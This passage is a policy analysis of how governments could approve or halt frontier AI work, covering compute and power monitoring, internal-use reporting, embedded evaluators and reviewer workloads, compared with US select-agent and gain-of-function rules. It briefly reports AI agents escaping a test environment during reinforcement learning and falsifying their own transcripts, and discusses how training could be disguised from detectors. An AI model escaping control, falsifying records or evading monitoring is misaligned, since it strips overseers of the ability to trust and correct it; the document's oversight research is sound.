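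A stop power gives companies a reason to underreport incidents, because their reports could lead to a suspension. A company might decide, for example, that an escaped agent was never really out of control. To get approval, by contrast, a company has to provide some information, though it has a reason to present it favourably. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent checks. This is a stronger objection to a stop power than to approval, since officials would rely on those records to justify an urgent order.

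Some bills fall between the two approaches. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. But the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A similar rule for internal use would give officials a fixed period to object before a company used a model for sensitive work. An understaffed agency would let most models through by missing the deadline, and the power to order a stop would again be the main protection.

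## What a regulator would have to watch

Officials can only approve or stop work they know about. A release is public, but a data centre may look the same from outside whether its chips are being used to train a new model, serve customers or run the company's own research. A regulator would have to find out whether a large run is under way, whether it matches the company's filing, and what the company does with the model afterwards, and no single source of information covers all three.

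| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it exposes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and data-centre records | Who has enough chips for a large run, and where | What the chips are doing | Expansion plans and suppliers | The records exist, mostly in private hands |
| Power use | Whether a chip or site is probably training a model | What the model can do, and how staff use it | How busy a site is | Laboratory tests and simulations |
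| Reports from cloud providers | Large jobs on rented chips, and who pays for them | Developers that own their data centres | Customers' names and spending | The US proposed a rule for foreign customers in 2024 |
| Signed training logs | What a run did, and on how many chips | Use of the finished model | The training recipe, unless the check conceals it | A design |
| Inspectors | Whether the network and access rights match the filing | Changes between visits | The site's weak points | Routine at nuclear plants |
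| Embedded evaluators | How models behave in training and internal use | Anything the company puts off limits | Code, models and staff discussions | Early pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Whistleblowers | Ignored warnings and undeclared projects | What staff don't know or are afraid to report | Whatever the employee passes on | California protects some employees |

### Counting chips and checking what they did

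A regulator would naturally start with chips, because a frontier run needs tens of thousands of them and only a few companies make them. Sellers, landlords and power companies keep records that would show who has a large cluster. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports on large clusters and on training runs above 10^26 operations, and to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

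Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but usually not what the customer is computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud company's customers might all be working for one actor, who could split a job into pieces and run them one after another or at the same time. Reporting rules would therefore need to cover linked accounts as well as large ones.

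A more ambitious approach is to store evidence on the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that work on verification still cites. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights from its memory that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep training records detailed enough to prove that the recorded training produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system. Ordinary consumer devices would be exempt.

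Inspectors could look for a hidden run by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a company hides a run on 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, and every chip in the run holds a snapshot of it. If inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one from the hidden run is 1 − 0.9^n. Checking 30 chips would give them a 96% chance. If the hidden run used only 1,000 chips, they would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. But at the chip speed assumed earlier for the example cluster, 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations.

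The calculation fails if the company can tamper with the chips' software or owns chips that nobody has recorded. The company also must not be able to invent an innocent-looking training history that ends in the same weights. Shavit treats this as a new version of an existing problem called proof of learning, in which someone has to show that they did the training they claim. Shavit broke the scheme down into narrow technical problems like this one, and the scheme is still a design.

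Training logs could be useful sooner, even without new chips. A developer could digitally sign each entry as the run proceeds, so that later changes could be detected. The July attack on Hugging Face is a reason to do this, because agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A signed log would let an official check whether the developer had exceeded its approved computation or added a new tool. It wouldn't help with a run that the developer never declared.

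Confidentiality is harder to protect, because a training log contains most of what a rival would want to know and a snapshot of the weights is a copy of all or part of the model. Shavit's design aims to keep models, data and training settings confidential. Inspectors might do this by running their checks on a computer that never leaves the company's building.

### Telling training from ordinary running

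Companies use the same chips for training and for inference (running a model to produce answers). During training, the chips repeat a cycle of calculating and updating the model's parameters many thousands of times, and each repetition affects their power draw.

Numerical precision is a less dependable sign of training. Some people expect training to need more precise numbers than inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* points out that Inflection AI used a low-precision format for a large training run. A chip could instead monitor whether the weights in its memory keep changing. The same report rates the feasibility of this idea as medium and gives a timescale of under three years.

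The best published evidence on identifying workloads from their power draw is *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current to a single Nvidia H200 chip with a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses current from outside the wire. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran seventeen language models and twenty-five jobs unrelated to AI. Their detector told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognise.

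They then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings to try to fool the detector. They trained an improved detector on some of the disguises and tested it on one it had not seen. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises, but a company could hide a run with just one disguise that works.

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when an inspector takes many readings. If an inspector took 1,000 readings a day from a site that only served customers, and the detector mistook 3% of them for training, it would raise 30 false alarms a day. Repeated readings would clear up most of them, unless the same feature of the site's normal work caused every error.

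A whole data centre is also much noisier than one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site with one dominant job, either training or inference, and a background of smaller training jobs. An outside meter records the site's total power. The detector looks for a faint rhythm and follows it as it drifts, and the paper also works out what it would take for an operator to hide that rhythm. All its power readings are simulated. Researchers have started studying the case that would matter most to an inspector, in which a company declares that it is serving customers but secretly does some training too. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of H200 recordings made for this purpose.

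Reinforcement learning is likely to be harder to spot than pretraining, yet it is the phase in which OpenAI's agent escaped in September. The model spends much of the run attempting tasks, and the chips producing those attempts are doing inference. If the developer updates the parameters on a separate group of chips, a meter on the rest would show ordinary inference.

Power readings can't identify internal use, because a model runs inference whether it is rewriting the company's training software or giving customers recipes. Better meters could help enforce a rule on large training runs, but a rule on internal use would have to rely on documents and people.

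### What companies should report about internal use

California, New York and the EU already require some reporting on internal models, but none specifies in detail what a company should tell officials. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of information to report, sorted into four categories. It covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, testing other models, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems.

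| Category | Examples of what a developer would report | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill, and how internal models differ from public ones | Outsiders can judge how dangerous a model may be and how fast research is moving | Rivals learn about new projects and may speed up their own |
| Usage | The model's tasks, how long it works without human direction, and how much of its work people review | Officials can see where an accident would do most harm | The company reveals its working methods and may attract criticism |
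| Safety mitigations | The monitoring in place, and the company's attempts to defeat it | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Thieves, or a misaligned model, could learn how to avoid the monitoring |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, and how staff report problems | Officials can judge the danger of abuse by insiders | Managers may avoid looking closely at their own practices, or excuse them by pointing to a worse rival |

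Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details confidentially to regulators or outside evaluators. They pick out four questions for companies that find the full list too much. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them? How do its internal models differ from its public ones? What safeguards do the internal models have? What share of changes to the training software does a human expert review, and how? The last question may be the most useful to an authority, because an inspector could compare the answer with the company's records.

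They gave lower priority to the number of models in internal use, how long each has been running, and the length of the tasks. That is a strange choice from a regulator's point of view, since an inspector can't ask about a model that isn't on a list. Adding this information would also take little extra work, because they already expect a company to inventory its internal models before it can start reporting.

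Reports would be due every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changed how it uses its internal models. A company that produced a new checkpoint every two weeks would produce about six between quarterly reports, so the definition of a significant change matters a lot. Charnock and colleagues leave that definition to future work but discuss a proposal that a company report whenever something undermines its previous safety case. The length of the report would depend on how much had changed. Congress may find a definition hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

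Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can easily check the reports, but they expect little deliberate deception because a written record could embarrass the company later. That gives companies a reason not to lie, but less reason to volunteer awkward facts that nobody has asked about, such as the posts on the German wiki.

### Embedded evaluators: the pledges and what followed

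Embedded evaluators could check such reports from inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing without such access is inadequate. Outsiders used to test the final checkpoint shortly before release, so they could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on how the company behaves, for example whether its monitors cover every internal use.

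Anthropic took its first step toward embedded evaluation on 18 September, with a plan for Accenture, a large consulting firm, to evaluate its models. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admitted that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It is paying Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

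The next dispute was over publication of the evaluators' reports. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over them, according to two people quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

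On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

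OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November it announced OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers, whether tests can bring this behaviour out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would detect it (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the plan).
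- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. A second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, has only preliminary agreement.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

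Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role was close to contract work. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

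Evaluators may also struggle to find out whom to ask. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, the group that uncovered the German wiki posts. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes her saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

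Those limits would have mattered in 2026. Someone reading staff messages every day might well have connected the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, while a team assigned to the largest training run might not have seen them.

Anthropic compares its scheme to the inspectors whom banking regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its inspectors or send them away. Kwon and Casper describe a similar arrangement at American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. METR has unusually good access at Anthropic, but only by agreement, and it can't order anything to stop. A law could give the same evaluators a right to enter and a duty to tell the authority about serious danger.

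### Employees who speak up

Employees can report things that no document shows, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, while Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's RAISE Act. The Institute for Security and Technology considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of a federal law to write, because Congress can copy older laws on financial fraud. But a court would need to know which disclosures the law protects, and terms such as "severe risk" have no agreed definition.

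In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputes the two men's account. If they are right, the dismissals suggest that a company may not keep its promise of openness. Even if they are wrong, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators.

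A legal right to talk to the authority would help if it also covered talking to evaluators working on the authority's behalf. Projects known only to a few trusted people would still go unreported. Governments can also obtain records through lawsuits, which can reveal a great deal, but usually long after the event. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

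### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose the government wanted to review every new model that companies use internally. Assume that there are six developers, that each puts a new checkpoint to internal use every two weeks, and that a review takes 20 reviewer-days. The yearly workload would be:

6 developers × 26 checkpoints = 156 reviews

156 reviews × 20 days = 3,120 reviewer-days

At 220 working days a year, that is about 14 full-time reviewers. That seems few for such a large industry, but any of the assumptions could be wrong, and the 20-day figure is the most doubtful.

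The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack took 18 reviewer-days on site, with AI agents doing much of the reading. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo's pilot will use about 500 reviewer-days in four months at one company, on alignment alone. If six people worked permanently at each of the six developers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, there would be 36 reviewers in total. Specialists in biological weapons or hacking would add to that number.

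The length of each review is a separate problem. If one reviewer spent 20 working days on a checkpoint, the decision would take about 28 calendar days, and two newer checkpoints would arrive before a 30-day review ended. Two reviewers could finish in half the time without increasing the total work per year, but they would still have to wait for the company's answers and for long tests to finish. Companies work much faster. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before it made Mythos Preview widely available to its staff.

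Officials could save effort by giving most checkpoints a quick look. If one in five needed a full review and the rest needed two days each, the total would fall to about 870 reviewer-days, or the work of four people. The result would then depend on the rule for choosing which checkpoints get a full review, and the company would supply most of the information for that choice. Approving jobs instead of versions, as discussed earlier, would reduce the load more predictably.

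Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each reviewer cost $500,000 a year including overheads, 14 would cost $7 million and 36 would cost $18 million. Congress gave the US institute, now called CAISI, up to $10 million in its first budget in 2024, which would not have paid for 36 reviewers. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute.

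CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026, compared with the 156 a year in this example. Most people who can do this work have jobs at the companies they would review, or could get one. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that faster government hiring would not close the gap in pay. It considers some movement of staff between the companies and CAISI close to unavoidable, which makes rules on conflicts of interest more important. Companies are also discussing a ban on evaluators working at two developers at once, which would stretch a small pool of experts further.

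The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the government could still do the reviews itself, because there are only about five frontier developers. It also suggests that if the agency misses a deadline, the law could give it a limited extension instead of letting the company go ahead automatically.

### The burden on companies and the danger of theft

Answering reviewers' questions would be a modest expense for a large developer. If company staff spent three days for every day a reviewer worked, each review would take 60 days of staff time, and 26 reviews a year would occupy about seven people. Charnock and colleagues did not study the cost of reporting, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company sets up its inventory and procedures. Engineers' time would be scarcer than money, because reviewers would want to talk to the few who understand a particular model, and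 those engineers are also building the next one.

Companies are likely to worry more about their secrets. They fear that embedded evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, according to the Reuters report, and one safeguard under discussion is to have company employees watch them. That would protect trade secrets, but employees would be less likely to bring a complaint to an evaluator while a colleague was watching.

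An authority's own files would be an even more attractive target. They would describe how six companies confine their models, where the monitoring fails and who can read the weights, so a thief could use them to plan break-ins at all six. Governments have a poor record of protecting sensitive files. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

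The safest approach is for officials to collect less. They could read safety cases and logs at the company's premises and take away only their own conclusions and a digital fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file, so officials could later prove what the company had shown them. OpenAI's pilots already provide for a secure on-site environment. But officials would depend on the company's machines and would need its cooperation to reopen a file for an appeal or an investigation.

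Reviewers rarely need a copy of the weights either, since they can test a model while it runs on the developer's servers. Tests that use classified information, such as some on nuclear or biological weapons, are an exception, because either the secret questions have to go to the company or the model has to go to a government computer. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for such work don't yet exist in usable form. For a few tests a year, a government computer that holds one model and then erases it would be a much smaller target than a permanent archive.

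## How dangerous biological research is approved, and what carries over

Scientists who work with dangerous germs already need government permission for some of their research, long before there is a product to sell. The United States controls this work through two systems. The select agent programme, which is based on a federal statute, controls who may hold certain pathogens and toxins. Gain-of-function review covers experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, and works almost entirely through conditions on federal research money.

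### Select agents: a licence for the laboratory

Congress ordered the select agent programme in 2002, and it began operating the next year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. The 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program describes each step, with figures.

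Officials start with a list of dangerous agents, which includes the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and the poison ricin. When deciding whether to list an agent that threatens people, CDC considers how badly it harms those exposed, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (GAO, 2023), a report by Congress's auditors. Changing the list requires a formal rule. In December 2024, APHIS published one that removed five pathogens, including the three bacteria that laboratories for which CDC is the lead agency had registered most often (APHIS, 2024).

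A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent then applies, naming the agents, the people who will have access, the work and the rooms. Inspectors visit, and if the laboratory meets the requirements, it receives a certificate covering the agents and work it described. This is officially called registration, but it works as an approval gate because officials judge the merits and can refuse. The certificate normally lasts three years. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held one, of which 36% were universities and colleges and 17% were commercial companies. One of the seven applicants that officials approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

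The FBI checks the records of everyone who would have access. The law bars people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and people in the country unlawfully, among others. By the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred. Four of them appealed, and none succeeded. Because the FBI is checking records, it can't detect a scientist with a clean past and bad intentions.

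Inspectors return, sometimes without warning, and made 196 visits in 2024. In 2025, they took 19 business days on average to issue a final report, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026). They met their 30-day target for 88% of reports, down from 100% in 2024. The program notes that both departments lost their funding for part of 2025. Inspectors tell the laboratory about serious dangers immediately.

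Very few experiments need their own approval. The rules single out three kinds:

- giving an agent resistance to a drug or chemical that it would not naturally acquire, if this could make the disease harder to control;
- making DNA with the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, which at present means only botulinum toxin;
- combining the original SARS virus with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19.

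Officials received two such requests in 2024, both for botulinum toxin, and approved both. They also approved 960 changes to existing certificates that year, about four per laboratory, and 551 of these altered the description of the work. A laboratory also needs permission before it sends an agent to another laboratory.

Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release at once. In 2024 they reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, which include needle pricks and spills. Most of the releases happened at laboratories outside the programme, such as those that find an agent in a patient's sample. Laboratories gave 945 people medical monitoring or treatment after exposures, and none fell ill. Officials can revoke a certificate or suspend all or part of it, but they did neither that year.

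The programme reports that work in the laboratories it regulates has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, and no illness among the public. That is a good record, but such accidents are rare enough that nobody can tell how many the rules prevented.

### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

The best-known failure was at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. In May 2015, the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway had for years been sending live anthrax spores to laboratories in many states and several other countries, while its staff believed that radiation had killed the spores. CDC had made a similar mistake in June 2014, when its staff moved live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory and potentially exposed many workers. GAO also lists a July 2014 incident in which FDA researchers found live smallpox virus in vials left in a cold room.

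The select agent rules don't apply to dead material, so a laboratory that believes it has killed a sample can ship it freely, even if nobody else has checked. An AI company can also be wrong in good faith about something only it has checked. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their test environments had no route to the internet. The smallpox case is closer to the problem of an undeclared model, because inspectors check what a laboratory has told them it holds, and nobody had told them about the vials.

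The rules also do not cover work just outside the list. CDC did not list SARS-CoV-2 during the pandemic, because every laboratory that found it in a patient would have had to report it, and only registered laboratories could have worked on vaccines and drugs. The law lets officials waive these duties in an emergency for at most 60 days. In November 2021 CDC listed hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus, after an official at one institution volunteered that it was planning such work. But in October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted results from a hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains, which the programme did not cover.

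### Gain-of-function research: conditions on federal money

In 2012 two research teams published experiments that made a dangerous bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. The work could help scientists spot a coming pandemic, but an accident or theft could start one. Laboratory errors such as those of 2014 made that risk harder to dismiss.

In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects. The pause did not make the work illegal. Two years later the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review. It also urged officials to find ways to oversee that subset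 regardless of who funded it.

The pause ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework known as P3CO. The agency considering a grant, usually NIH, first decided whether the proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, the agency referred the proposal to a review group in the department. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Its recommendation did not bind the funding agency.

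The group reviewed only four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the HHS office that coordinated the reviews. Two were influenza studies that NIH had funded in 2013 and that the pause had interrupted. The group accepted both with changes in 2018, and funding for the experiments resumed in 2019. It rejected the riskiest parts of the other two, which were referred in 2019 and 2024. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 project.

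The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that the panel let almost all the experiments proceed without modification, but ASPR's account contradicts that. GAO gives a different account of the 2019 case, in which the panel would have accepted the project with extra safeguards and NIH then chose to fund a safer version. By both ASPR's and GAO's accounts, the panel could influence the projects that reached it, but very few projects did.

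### Who decided what counted

GAO's main criticism in 2023 was that HHS had set no standard for the words "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Officials at HHS and CDC agreed that more clarity would help, while NIH considered the criteria well defined. Yet the NIH institute responsible for every referral up to September 2022 had written its own guidance advising staff to refer a project if in doubt.

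HHS also kept the names of the review group's members secret, partly because officials had received threats. GAO could not judge whether the members had the right expertise and urged HHS to publish at least the members' qualifications and how they applied the criteria.

The most heated dispute involved EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with NIH money and passed some of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH did not refer the work to the review group. It told GAO that the bat viruses did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen because nobody had shown that they infect humans, and that it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to people. HHS OIG, the department's inspector general, found in an audit that NIH had used its discretion in not referring the work, and had identified risks in the research but not monitored it effectively.

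As a safeguard, the NIH grant required EcoHealth to notify the agency immediately if a virus grew faster than a set benchmark. According to the audit, as quoted by The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, a report due in September 2019 arrived in August 2021, after NIH had asked for it. NIH then believed that one experiment had enhanced growth by more than one log, or tenfold. That should have triggered an immediate notice, and might have led to the outside review that NIH had earlier considered unnecessary. According to Fox News, EcoHealth disputes that the experiment showed the kind of enhanced growth it had to report. This dispute is separate from the question of where Covid-19 came from.

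The biosecurity advisory board's draft report of January 2023 found that researchers and their institutions had too small a role in identifying risky work, according to Ripon Advance's *McMorris Rodgers*. Reason magazine objected that under the Biden administration's 2024 policy, funding agencies would still have chosen which experiments got tougher scrutiny. It reported that biosafety advocates want an independent overseer outside the department that funds the research, which would require an act of Congress.

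### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy merged gain-of-function review with the rules on "dual-use" research, which is legitimate work that others could misuse. The policy never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that it was due to start on 6 May 2025 and that universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

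The replacement came almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy also replaces those of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

The federal government can no longer fund dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers an experiment if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, making a vaccine less effective against it, and recreating an extinct agent. The starting agent doesn't have to be a known danger to people, so the bat virus argument would no longer decide whether the ban applies.

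Research that might lead to one of these outcomes can still get money after a review:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could qualify. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
2. The funding agency checks the statement and looks for projects that researchers have wrongly described as harmless.
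3. A single review body for the whole government examines the project and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency.
4. The funding agency decides. If it approves the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the safety plan.

If the work later appears to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which can require people who defraud the government to pay three times the loss.

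The researcher still makes the first decision about what counts as dangerous research, but a review body can now audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless each year. If it picked them at random, a university that made the same false statement in four proposals would face at most a 68% chance (1 − 0.75^4) of having at least one audited. The body is less independent than its full name, "independent third-party review body", implies, because the funding agencies set it up and don't have to follow its advice.

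The policy partly addresses GAO's complaint about undefined words. Under its definition, research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". But the policy does not define the "substantial risk" that triggers the ban. Researchers also have a stronger reason to describe a project as harmless than they did under the 2017 framework, because admitting that a project falls under the ban means losing the funding, while admitting that one qualified under the framework meant facing a review.

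The new system may not be working until 2027. The policy required the agencies to set up the review body by mid-October 2026 and issue their guidance by mid-January 2027, and the 2025 suspension continues until both are in place.

Privately funded work remains the largest gap. GAO found in 2023 that HHS didn't oversee it unless it involved select agents, and White House officials couldn't say how much of it there was. The 2025 order called for a strategy within 180 days to address it, including a proposal to Congress, according to PolicyRisk. The new policy of July 2026 left the issue to a working group and acknowledged that stopping all such research would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report their privately funded gain-of-function work each year. The government only "strongly encourages" everyone else to follow its rules.

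### Comparing the two systems with AI

| Feature | Select agent programme | Gain-of-function review, 2026 policy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute | Conditions on federal money | Reporting laws in some states and the EU, with no approval law in force |
| What brings work under the rule | A name on a list | An expected outcome | Proposals use computation, tested ability or access |
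| Who first decides whether it applies | The officials who write the list | The researcher | Usually the developer |
| Private companies | Covered | Mostly outside, unless they take federal money | They do most of the work |
| What officials approve | The laboratory and its staff, plus a few experiments | One project | Proposals differ: a run, a model, a job or a company |
| If the work changes | The laboratory applies to amend its certificate | The researcher stops and reports | The model may change every few weeks |

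*AI Model Registries* (2024), a paper proposing that governments keep registers of AI models, uses the select agent programme as a precedent. It describes the programme's national database, for which laboratories must disclose a responsible contact, the agents they will handle, who has access, and their safety and security measures. It contrasts this with the "abnormally undeveloped regulatory environment" of frontier models. A similar filing from AI developers would give officials far more than the names and addresses the FRONTIER Act requires. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the select agent programme also inspects laboratories before issuing a certificate. Without an inspection, officials would have only the developer's own account.

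**Regulating a named organism is easier than regulating an ability.** A laboratory can test whether a sample contains plague bacteria, and the answer will be the same next month. A new AI model's name doesn't show whether it can break into a hospital's network, so someone has to test it, and the result depends on the testers' tools and effort. A compute threshold is the closest thing AI has to a list of dangerous organisms, because anyone can check it in advance, but like the list, it misses dangerous work that falls just outside it.

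Defining the danger by outcome closes that gap but requires a forecast, whether the phrase is "reasonably anticipated to create an enhanced pathogen" or "likely to produce a model with dangerous hacking skills." Biology's experience suggests that who makes the forecast matters as much as the wording. When NIH, the funding agency, made it, four projects reached the review group in about eight years. An AI company forecasting its own next model has more money at stake than NIH did, so the law would need someone else to check the forecasts. With only about five frontier developers, a government could check all of them instead of a quarter.

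The bat virus decision shows a risk of basing approval rules on an earlier model's abilities. NIH treated the work as outside the framework because the starting viruses had no record of infecting people. Under such rules, a developer whose last model had shown no dangerous skill would likewise need no approval for the training run that produced such a skill.

**Funding conditions wouldn't reach the leading AI companies, because they pay for training with private money.** The government could attach conditions to its own purchases of AI, but a company could turn down the contracts, and a model kept for its own researchers might never be covered by one. Only a statute such as the one behind the select agent programme would cover every developer. That programme already covers commercial laboratories, which answers the objection that the government can't license private research.

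**Project approval suits experiments with a beginning and an end.** A grant proposal describes a few experiments, and reviewers can compare the results with the proposal. An AI training run rarely keeps to its original plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends something closer to continuous oversight for AI-enabled biological research. Officials would weigh a model's abilities, its intended uses and any safer alternatives before the research starts, and review them throughout.

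The select agent programme copes better with change, because officials license the laboratory and then deal with amendments. They approved 960 amendments in 2024, about six times the 156 checkpoint reviews a year estimated earlier for six developers. A bigger difficulty than the volume of work is that officials would have to find out what each new checkpoint does, whereas they already know what plague does when they approve a new room for plague research. An inspection report that takes 19 business days would also be too slow for models that change every two weeks.

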